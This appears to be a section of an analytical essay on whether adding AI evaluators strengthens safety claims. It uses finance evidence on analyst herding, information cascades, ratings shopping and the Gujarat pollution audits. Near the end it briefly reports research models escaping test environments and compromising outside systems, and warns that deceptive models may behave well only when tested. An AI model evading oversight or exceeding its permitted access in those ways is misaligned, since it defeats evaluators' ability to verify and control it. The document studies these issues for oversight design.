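The mergers also affected credit rating agencies, which get their fees from the companies they rate. *Do Security Analysts Discipline Credit Rating Agencies?* (Fong, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found that ratings became more optimistic when a company lost stock analysts. The effect was strongest for companies that were close to default or had few bond analysts. Scrutiny by one group of evaluators can therefore make another group more careful, even when the second group gets its fees from the company it evaluates.

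### How far to trust a reused experiment

All of this evidence comes from brokerage mergers and closures, which researchers have also used to study many other outcomes. *The Real Effects of Financial Shocks* reports that companies that lost an analyst cut their investment by 1.9% of total assets. Abdulsalam, in *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, found that companies treated their employees better after losing an analyst. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* uses the same events to study toxic emissions.

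This makes false positives more likely. If researchers test a hundred outcomes that an event didn't affect, about five will look significant at the 5% level by chance. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, examined two other events that economists have used repeatedly. One was the passage of state laws that made corporate takeovers harder. Researchers had tested 114 outcomes of these laws and reported 73 as significant, but only 28 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

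Heath and colleagues suggest using a stricter significance test as findings from the same event accumulate. The usual test requires an estimate about 1.96 times its standard error. They recommend at least 2.5 times after five earlier findings and 3.0 times after twenty. They did not re-test the brokerage mergers. Hong and Kacperczyk's main estimates are only about 1.9 and 2.0 times their standard errors, too low to pass the stricter tests. But their study introduced the merger method, and when Heath and colleagues order findings by date, they apply a lower threshold to the early ones. The correction is a bigger problem for the later studies, including those on company reporting and credit ratings.

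Reuse also raises doubts about why forecasts became more optimistic. If companies that lose an analyst also publish less informative accounts, the remaining analysts may have to rely more on managers, who tend to be optimistic. Forecasts could then become more optimistic even if no analyst felt less pressure from rivals. Hong and Kacperczyk's finding that actual earnings stayed the same doesn't rule this out. Losing an analyst led to more optimism in either case, but if the cause depends on company accounts, it might have no equivalent in AI.

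### Comparing analysts with AI evaluators

Some of the conditions behind the finance results also exist in AI. Evaluators who want early access to models have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, much as analysts do with companies. Only a handful of outside organizations examine most models in depth, and the finance effect was largest when five or fewer analysts covered a stock. One independent evaluator could also make it harder for others to overlook a problem. If UK AISI reported a working attack on a model's safeguards, for example, another evaluator would look foolish calling them unbreakable.

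The comparison with forecasts is imperfect because outsiders make forecasts, whereas developers write their own risk reports, which are more like a company's accounts. Irani and Oesch's results are therefore a closer parallel than Hong and Kacperczyk's, and they suggest that outside scrutiny can improve what an organization publishes about itself. But companies prepare their accounts under detailed rules, and auditors check them. Developers have much more freedom in how they describe risk, so scrutiny could improve their reports more, but developers could also ignore it more easily.

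A more serious difference is that catastrophes, unlike earnings reports, are too rare to expose bad judgment. Clients and employers can see from an analyst's record that the forecasts are always too optimistic, but an evaluator who wrongly calls a model safe may never be found out. Competition should improve accuracy more on narrower claims, such as that no one can break a particular safeguard, because a rival can prove those wrong within weeks.

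Hong and Kacperczyk found a hint that competition might matter even more when claims are hard to check. After the mergers, analysts' forecasts of long-term growth rose by about 9% of a standard deviation, roughly twice the relative increase in annual earnings forecasts. They suggest this may be because long-term forecasts are harder to verify. But they had no actual outcomes to compare with the growth forecasts, so they could show only that analysts became more optimistic, not that the forecasts became less accurate. Long-term growth also becomes known eventually, while the true size of a small risk of catastrophe may never be known.

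AI developers also have more control over who examines them than companies have over who analyzes their stock. Anyone can forecast a company's earnings from its public accounts, and Whitney did not need Citibank's permission to publish. But a developer decides who may test a model before release and can set conditions on what testers publish. If it can exclude critics, it may not need to win them over. Both of Hong and Kacperczyk's explanations depend on the company having to deal with whichever analysts cover it, so they apply better to public testing after release than to testing by invitation.

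Disagreement is also easier to see among analysts than among AI evaluators, because analysts all forecast the same measure. If nineteen expect earnings of $5 a share and one expects $2, the conflict is obvious, and the company's results will show which forecast was closer. Analysts sometimes shade their forecasts toward one another's, which hides some of the disagreement. Two AI evaluators may reach opposite conclusions because they tested different things, and a developer can emphasize the more comforting conclusion.

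AI evaluators may also be biased in different directions. Stock analysts have well-documented reasons to be too optimistic, so pressure from rivals mostly pushes them toward the truth. Some AI evaluators may want to please developers, while others may have supporters who expect to hear that AI is dangerous. Adding evaluators of both kinds could balance out their errors, or it could give each audience a report it likes, as the catering theory predicts.

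In the mergers, stocks lost analysts, and adding an evaluator to an AI model may not have the opposite effect. The remaining analysts already know the company and can adjust their forecasts at once, but a new evaluator may need months to build tests and earn a reputation before a developer has reason to worry about what it will publish. No one has yet run a comparable study of AI evaluators, so the finance results are a reason to expect some benefit from adding them, but they don't show how large it would be.

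## The case against counting evaluators: copying and shared errors

Stock analysts read one another's forecasts and the same company accounts, so ten forecasts can contain much less information than ten independent ones. If AI evaluators also copy one another and rely on the same sources, a high evaluator count makes a safety claim look better supported than it is, and a few evaluators who work differently from one another may provide more information than many who work alike.

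Copying is one reason evaluators make the same mistakes. Economists call it herding when people move their published judgments toward those of others instead of reporting their own evidence. Evaluators who never see one another's work can also make correlated errors if they use the same benchmark or have the same limited access to a model.

### The effective number of evaluators

Suppose n evaluators each estimate the probability that a model has a serious flaw, and each estimate has a standard deviation of σ around the truth. Let r be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The variance of the average then includes n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ²:

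variance of average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m fully independent evaluators has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of evaluators, meaning the number of independent evaluators that would be equally precise:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.3, ten evaluators are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of their average is 6.1 points, compared with 3.2 for ten independent evaluators. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is about 3.3 when r = 0.3. At that correlation, it would take 21 evaluators to match three independent ones.

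| Evaluators | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

These values of r are illustrative, not measured. The formula also assumes that every pair of evaluators is equally correlated, which makes newcomers look more alike than they are. If nine evaluators have r = 0.3, adding a tenth with the same correlation to the others raises the effective number by only 0.06. A tenth whose errors were independent of the others' would raise it by 1, if whoever combined the estimates gave the newcomer enough weight.

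The effective number measures only precision, so it doesn't account for any bias that all the evaluators share.

### A shared blind spot

Shared methods also limit what a group can find. Ten independent evaluators who each have a 10% chance of finding a flaw will find it 65% of the time. Now suppose that all ten use the same set of tests and that 30% of serious flaws lie outside it. Nobody can find those flaws, so the group's chance falls to:

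0.7 × 65% = 46%

Twenty evaluators would have a 61% chance, and no number could have more than 70%.

A clean result is then weaker evidence too. If 20% of models have a serious flaw, ten clean reports lower the chance that a model has one only to 12%, compared with 8% without the blind spot. With the blind spot, even an unlimited number of clean reports could not lower it below 7%.

The larger the group, the more it gains from an evaluator who tries something different. Once twenty evaluators have used the shared tests, a twenty-first who repeats them raises the chance of finding the flaw by 0.9 percentage points. An evaluator with a 10% chance of finding a flaw that those tests can't detect would raise it by 3 points.

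Capture-recapture, which estimates the number of remaining flaws from the overlap between evaluators' lists, cannot reveal a blind spot that all the evaluators share. A flaw that nobody can find never appears on any list, so it doesn't affect the overlap. Two evaluators with the same blind spot could correctly estimate that they had found nearly everything their tests can detect, but the estimate would leave out the flaws their tests can't detect.

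### Why sensible people ignore their own evidence

Copying can be rational. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A.

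The second person can infer that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so her choice gives the third person no information, and he faces the same decision she did. All 100 people go to A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

This is an information cascade, in which people do best to follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Nobody in the line is lazy or dishonest, but each person who follows the others fails to pass on evidence that later people could have used.

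Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often a cascade ends in the wrong answer. To apply their model to AI, suppose that evaluators take turns judging whether a system is safe, and that "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand. Each evaluator has private evidence that points to the truth 70% of the time. They see the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and they toss a coin when the two answers seem equally likely.

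The first evaluator follows her own evidence. The second agrees with her if his evidence supports her verdict and tosses a coin if it conflicts. His evidence is right 70% of the time, so he repeats a correct first verdict 85% of the time (70% plus half of 30%) and a wrong one 65% of the time (30% plus half of 70%).

Suppose the first two evaluators both say "safe", but the third evaluator's evidence says "unsafe". The probability of this combination is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.179 if the model is safe, and 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.137 if it is unsafe. The model is still more likely to be safe, at about 57%, so the third evaluator also says "safe". Every later evaluator reasons the same way, so their verdicts reveal no new evidence.

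After two verdicts, there is a 59.5% chance that the group has settled on the truth (0.7 × 0.85) and a 19.5% chance that it has settled on the wrong answer (0.3 × 0.65). In the other 21% of cases the two verdicts conflict and cancel out, and the third evaluator starts afresh. The chance that the group eventually settles on the truth is therefore:

0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 75%

This 75% is only slightly better than the 70% that one evaluator achieves alone, and it doesn't rise as more evaluators join. If nine evaluators judged the model independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Unanimous verdicts in a cascade are even more misleading. Nine independent verdicts of "safe" would make it more than 99.9% likely that the model was safe, but nine in a cascade make it only 75% likely.

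In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the research that followed, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) compare this outcome with what people could achieve if they saw all the earlier evidence. A long enough line of people would then almost certainly reach the truth, which is an improvement on each person relying on their own evidence alone. A cascade always provides less than half of that improvement, and about 18% of it when each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. One real case they cite is that of transplant patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

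A respected first evaluator can make the group less accurate. If everyone knows that the first evaluator's evidence is slightly better than their own, the second will copy the first's judgment, and so will all the rest, leaving the group only as accurate as that one evaluator. According to the Talmud, judges on the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior ones could not simply defer to their seniors.

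Cascades happen because a verdict can hide the evidence behind it. Publishing the evidence solves the problem. Giving a finely graded answer, such as a probability, usually does too, because even a small difference in evidence will change the number. But adding only one more option can backfire. Suppose "unsafe" counts as 0 and "safe" as 1, and evaluators want to minimize their loss, the squared distance between their answer and the truth. With only those two answers, the first evaluator follows her evidence and expects a loss of 0.3. If she can also answer 0.5, which guarantees a loss of 0.25, she will choose it whatever her evidence is, and so will everyone after her. Evaluators might settle on a middle rating in much the same way on a coarse scale like "very low", "low" and "moderate".

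Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little evidence that one new public result can break them. A working jailbreak would easily do this, since other evaluators can rerun it instead of weighing one opinion against another. The cascade argument is therefore weak for claims that a demonstration can disprove, but much stronger for an overall rating of catastrophic risk, which nobody can check quickly.

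### Copying to protect a reputation

People in a cascade believe what they publish, but other copying may be less sincere. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued that a manager may imitate an earlier manager to look competent. Banerjee points out that the managers in their model gain by convincing somebody else that they are right, whereas the diners in his restaurant example only want a good meal.

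The argument works if skilled people tend to see the same thing while unskilled people see noise. A mistake that several people make together then looks like bad luck, and a mistake that one person makes alone looks like incompetence. For example, suppose that a client hires evaluators A and B, and each has a 50% chance of being skilled. Skilled evaluators all reach the same conclusion, which is right 80% of the time, and unskilled ones guess. If the client assumes that both report honestly, the chance that A is skilled will be:

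| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 65% | 53% |
| A is wrong | 13% | 46% |

Being wrong along with evaluator B hardly damages evaluator A's reputation, but being wrong alone ruins it. A even gets less credit for being right alone than for being right along with B. If A sees B's verdict first, it is therefore safer for A to repeat it. This can happen with only two evaluators, whereas in Banerjee's model copying does no harm in a group of two.

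Real rewards can be quite different. Meredith Whitney became famous for being right about Citibank when other analysts had kept quiet. An evaluator who hopes for similar success has a reason to exaggerate any disagreement with the others.

### Do stock analysts copy one another?

If reputation drives copying, the people with the most fragile reputations should copy most. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones, were slower to publish and revised their forecasts more often. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and after bold forecasts (ones far from the consensus) even when the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

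Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, called a forecast bold if it departed from both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast. Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones and came more often from analysts with more experience, a better record or a job at a larger brokerage. Analysts with good information have the most reason to depart from the consensus, so the result doesn't show that a timid analyst would become more accurate by being bold. It still fits the idea that the consensus loses information when junior people hold back.

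However, staying close to the consensus is weak evidence of copying, because analysts who read the same accounts should reach similar conclusions. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) used a test that allows for shared information and found the opposite of herding.

Their test looks for the errors that copying would produce. Suppose the consensus is $5.00 a share and an analyst privately expects $5.40. If she publishes $5.40, earnings should turn out above her forecast about as often as below it. If she moves toward the consensus and publishes $5.20, earnings will beat her forecast more than half the time. If she exaggerates and publishes $5.60, they will fall short more than half the time. Bernhardt and colleagues found the pattern that exaggeration would produce, which they call anti-herding. Analysts published forecasts further from the consensus than their private information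 justified.

*Do financial analysts herd?* (the study's title) uses a different test and finds strong evidence for herding.

If analysts want their forecasts to be close to each other, the forecasts should bunch more tightly as more analysts join, whereas if they want to stand out, the forecasts should spread. A natural experiment pointed to bunching. If AI evaluators have the same incentive, adding more of them could itself make them less independent.

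Some apparent herding may not be real. Clements (2017), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, showed that the usual tests wrongly indicate herding when forecasters differ because of random noise. A forecaster whose number is too high by accident will probably publish a lower one next time, which looks like a move toward the consensus even if the forecaster never saw the consensus.

In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt tested for herding in forecasts for nine currencies from 1995 to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. One kind of test suggested herding in 86% of cases, but in only 44% when they used an earlier consensus instead of the current one. Other tests more often suggested anti-herding. The researchers attribute the differences between forecasters mainly to differing views and noise.

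The currency forecasts were still bad. One month ahead, the typical error of the consensus was 30% to 53% larger than the error from assuming that the exchange rate would stay the same. With dozens of forecasters, individual mistakes should mostly have cancelled out, so much of the extra error must have come from mistakes that the forecasters shared. Evidence that forecasters did not copy each other therefore does not show that their errors were independent.

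### An experiment in hiding other people's forecasts

The best evidence on what copying does to a group comes from Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast company earnings. About a third of the users studied in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) were financial professionals, and the rest included students and people working in other industries. Before making a forecast, users could view a page showing everyone else's, and the site recorded whether they viewed it.

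Da and Huang first studied 2,147 quarterly earnings announcements, each with at least ten forecasts. Users who had looked at the page were individually more accurate, but they made the group less accurate. For 59% of the announcements, the average forecast of users who hadn't looked was closer to actual earnings than the average of those who had.

A small example shows how both things can be true. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share. One user forecasts 90 and another, working alone, forecasts 112. Their average is 101, only 1 cent off. If the second user sees the first forecast and moves halfway toward it, to 101, that user's error shrinks from 12 cents to 1. But the average is now 95.5, which is 4.5 cents off, because the second user's error no longer cancels the first's. In general:

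squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Copying reduces both terms on the right, and on Estimize it usually reduced diversity more.

Users who looked at the page may have differed from those who didn't, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the company in 2015. They chose stocks at random, then randomly chose users to see a page that hid the other Estimize forecasts but still showed the Wall Street consensus. They paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a different user who could see everything, and kept the 103 announcements that had at least 15 such pairs.

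Individual blind forecasts were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a cent, but their average was the more accurate one in 62 of the 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, which seems too small. If the two methods were equally good and the cases independent, the blind average would win at least 62 times about 2% of the time. That is still reasonable evidence that hiding forecasts helped.

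In a pilot covering 13 of the announcements, users made a blind forecast, then saw everyone else's and could revise their own. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten announcements, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were tiny, and the average error was about the same for both methods. The blind averages were closer by a total of about 3.2 cents across the ten announcements, but further off by about the same total across the two where they were less accurate, nearly all of it on one company, Gilead.

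Estimize found the results convincing and began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone in November 2015. Its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's for 56.7% of stocks before the experiment, and for 64.1% of the same stocks in the year after the switch. Other things could have changed over that time, but the improvement did not come just from having more forecasters, because Da and Huang found a similar improvement when they compared groups of similar size.

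Small blind groups did about as well as large open ones, which bears on whether numbers or independence matter more. Before the switch, groups of more than 30 forecasts beat Wall Street 62% of the time, and groups of ten or fewer did so 55% of the time. After it, the small groups did so 64% of the time. The small and large groups covered different stocks, though, and some may have been easier to forecast.

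Da and Huang also measured users' influence with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A user counted as influential if many others, especially other influential users, viewed that user's forecasts. Influential users were no more accurate than other users. When they forecast earnings above the consensus, the consensus tended to rise afterwards, even when a falling share price suggested that they were too optimistic.

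Sometimes the people being followed do know more. In *Balancing Act*, Peyravan, Rountree and Sivaramakrishnan studied companies that had taken out large loans. Analysts with ties to the lenders probably had better information about these companies. After a loan, other analysts moved their forecasts toward those of the connected analysts and became more accurate. But investors reacted less to the followers' forecasts, which suggests that they contained less new information. An AI evaluator with little access might likewise improve its own report by following a better-informed evaluator, without giving readers much additional evidence.

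### When agreement is good evidence

Supporters of more evaluators can reply that people often agree because the evidence is good. The finance professor Narasimhan Jegadeesh makes this point about analysts in *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (Emory Business, 2011). When a company announces strong results, many analysts raise their forecasts at about the same time, and they are right to. If ten AI evaluators call a safeguard weak after watching the same jailbreak work, it would be wrong to dismiss their verdict as herding.

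This reply justifies accepting the verdict, but not treating each evaluator as separate evidence for it. Ten evaluators who rely on one jailbreak provide about as much evidence as one evaluator who demonstrates it. That hardly matters for a jailbreak, because one demonstration is enough to show that it works. But if ten evaluators call a model safe because they all trust the same benchmark, their agreement is no more reliable than the benchmark.

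The simplest way to check for copying is to collect each evaluator's verdict before anyone sees the others', as Estimize did. If these sealed verdicts agree, the evaluators cannot have copied them from one another. If the verdicts differ at first and converge after the evaluators compare notes, it matters why people changed their minds. A new test result is a good reason to change a verdict, and a much stronger one than being outnumbered.

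Sealed verdicts do not rule out shared blind spots. Detecting those requires cases where somebody knows the right answer. A developer could, for example, plant 100 flaws in a test version of a model and give it to two evaluators. If each misses 40 flaws and their misses are independent, about 16 flaws should escape both. If 23 escape both, the correlation between their misses is about 0.3:

(0.23 − 0.4²) / (0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.3

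Some flaws are harder for everyone to find, so even evaluators with quite different methods would miss some of the same ones. Comparing flaws of similar difficulty would help to separate this effect from the effect of shared methods. The planted flaws would also have to resemble real ones, and a developer can only plant kinds of flaw it has already thought of.

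## The case that selection, payment and access matter more than number

Sealed verdicts stop evaluators from influencing one another, but they don't limit the developer, which often decides whom to invite, what to show them and which findings to publish. If the developer misuses this power, ten evaluators can leave the public worse informed than one would. On this view, a single evaluator that the developer did not choose, cannot silence and must let in would be better than many weak ones. Most of the evidence comes from other markets in which the examined party chooses its examiner.

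### Publishing the best of several ratings

Companies that sell bonds or more complicated securities usually pay a credit rating agency to judge how likely buyers are to get their money back. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models what happens when a seller can look at several ratings and publish only the best, a practice called ratings shopping. For complex products, an agency typically gives the seller a private "shadow rating", which becomes public only if the seller pays the agency to publish it.

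Every agency in the model is honest, and its errors average out to zero. But the published rating is the highest of several, which is likely to be an overestimate, so published ratings are too high on average.

The same thing could happen to AI safety claims. Suppose that evaluators estimate the probability that a model has a serious flaw, and that their errors are unbiased, independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The developer can publish either the average of the estimates or only the lowest one:

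| Evaluators | Typical error of the average (points) | Understatement if only the lowest is published (points) | Typical error of the lowest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 15.4 | 16.5 |

If a model's true probability of a flaw is 40% and only the lowest of ten honest, unbiased estimates is published, the published figure would be about 25% on average. Adding evaluators makes the average estimate more accurate but the lowest one less accurate. Skreta and Veldkamp likewise conclude that more competition among rating agencies would increase the bias, because sellers would have more ratings to choose from.

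In the model, whether sellers shop for ratings depends on how complex the asset is. Investors pay more for an asset when they are less uncertain about it, so if the asset is simple and the ratings nearly agree, the seller does best to publish them all. Above a certain level of complexity, the ratings differ enough that the seller profits by hiding the worse one. A seller might make an asset more complex to get a wider spread of ratings. But if ratings become too noisy, investors largely ignore them and an extra one is worth little.

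For shopping to affect prices, investors must also underestimate how common it is. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that investors could easily have done so before the 2008 financial crisis, because sales of complex products had grown so quickly. Annual sales of one kind rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

This theory explains how honest ratings could mislead, but doesn't measure how often they did. A developer will also rarely have ten comparable numbers to choose from, though it can still choose which findings to quote in a system card.

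One remedy is to make investors pay for ratings, which removes the seller's influence. But investors can use ratings that others have paid for, and if too many do, nobody will produce any. Another remedy is to make sellers disclose every rating. This is difficult because sellers often change a product after seeing an unpublished "shadow" rating, which then describes a product they never sold. A developer could similarly explain that an unfavorable report was about an earlier version of its model.

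### A third rating agency

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of corporate bonds. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, grew from issuing fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly to see how the two older agencies responded.

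Their ratings got worse on all three of the study's measures. They became more generous. A 14-point rise in Fitch's market share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. With stricter controls, the figure was one in nine and the result was statistically weaker. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

The third measure was how well S&P's ratings predicted default. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated as speculative were more likely to default within three years than those it rated as safer, by a factor of 7.7 when Fitch's share was low but only 2.2 when it was high.

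Becker and Milbourn don't think ratings shopping explains this, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all publicly issued, taxable U.S. corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. They think competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations. A strict agency gives up some business now to build a reputation that will bring in profits later. If a rival will take some of those profits, the agency has less reason to be strict.

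Fitch did not expand at random, so something else about the industries where it grew could have caused the decline. Becker and Milbourn found that its growth was unrelated to how much an industry was borrowing. Companies' accounts also predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries had not become harder to judge. These checks help, but they are weaker than an experiment. Bae, Kang and Wang later revisited the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), comparing the view that competition inflates ratings with the view that agencies won't risk their reputations.

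The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, another agency, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite research on insurers that found a second rating agency made ratings more informative.

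Becker and Milbourn's main result is the opposite of what Hong and Kacperczyk found for stock analysts, whose forecasts became less optimistic with more competition. Becker and Milbourn suggest two differences that might explain this. Companies pay for their own ratings, whereas investors indirectly pay for analysts' work. Analysts also find out within months whether they were right, while a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years. An AI evaluator paid by a developer to assess catastrophic risk resembles a rating agency in both respects, so the credit rating result may better predict the effect of adding such evaluators.

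### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that selection and payment matter comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator required heavily polluting plants to get an outside audit every year, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

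Rules against abuse already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed their certificates to be revoked for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

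The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
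- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still using it and took the readings again. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as complying.

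The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the improvement held up when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under one system with its work under the other, so the arrival of better auditors does not fully explain it. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%.

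Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms took part in the two regions and competed hard on price. Another firm would have given plants one more chance to find a lenient auditor.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Plants could still bribe better-paid auditors if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat readings alone would give auditors little reason to change, since plants would still prefer to hire lenient ones. A randomly assigned auditor would still cut corners if the fee did not cover the work.

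Some of this could carry over to AI. A government or independent fund could assign evaluators and pay them, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of their tests on the same version of the model. But nobody can repeat a measurement of catastrophic risk, because there is no agreed way to measure it. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the experiment it cut off utilities to about one in ten. An honest report about an AI model may have less effect if nobody has to act on it.

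### What a developer can let evaluators see

Access determines which flaws an evaluator can find. Suppose an outsider using the public version of a model has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw, and someone with deeper access has a 50% chance. Ten outsiders working independently would have about a 40% chance of finding it between them, which is still lower than that of the one evaluator with deeper access. If the evidence exists only in the developer's records, no number of outsiders could find the flaw.

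In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, Holz describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but writes that nobody outside them had any way to discover or verify it.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

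Evaluators with no special access have to wait for the public release, where safeguards may hide what the model can do and usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests. Evaluators with black-box access can prompt the model before release and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. The developer may also switch off the model's classifiers or provide a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, which lets evaluators separate what the model can do from what the safeguards block.

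Grey-box access also shows evaluators some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. This can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a model would give one exact dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator would need about 23,000 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it. With the word probabilities, the evaluator can calculate directly how likely that answer is. White-box access shows evaluators all of the internals and lets them fine-tune the model (train it further).

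If a model can detect when it is being tested, evaluators may need to see inside it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a model, if deceptive, could behave well in tests and differently after release. Adding evaluators who only read its answers would not help much, because those answers could mislead them all in the same way. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Access to the model's internals may not be enough, because evaluators must also be able to interpret what they see.

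With information such as the model's training data, the developer's own test results and details of the safeguards, evaluators can look for gaps in the developer's work instead of repeating it. The time they get before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design new tests or fix broken ones.

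Deeper access creates risks and extra work for developers. Outsiders can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Developers also have to spend staff time on supervision. Charnock and colleagues think that methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, can probably manage these problems.

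### Access levels and assurance levels

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't specify what that includes. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they believe match three standards named in the code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Standard in the code |
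|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Large jumps in capability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation | "More innovative" processes |

These levels would make evaluator counts easier to interpret, because a system card that gives only the number and names of its evaluators doesn't show whether they worked at AL1 or AL3.

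A developer could give generous access to a model while concealing how it uses the model internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose auditing whole companies. Auditors would see such things as records of decisions and of how the company uses its computers, and would interview staff. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

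- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all developers of advanced AI. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
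- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, but is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Even the best audits today therefore can't rule out that a developer is misleading its auditors. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, but here they are admitting a weakness in their own field.

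Some developers have promised more access than they have so far given. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement gave them less access than employees have.

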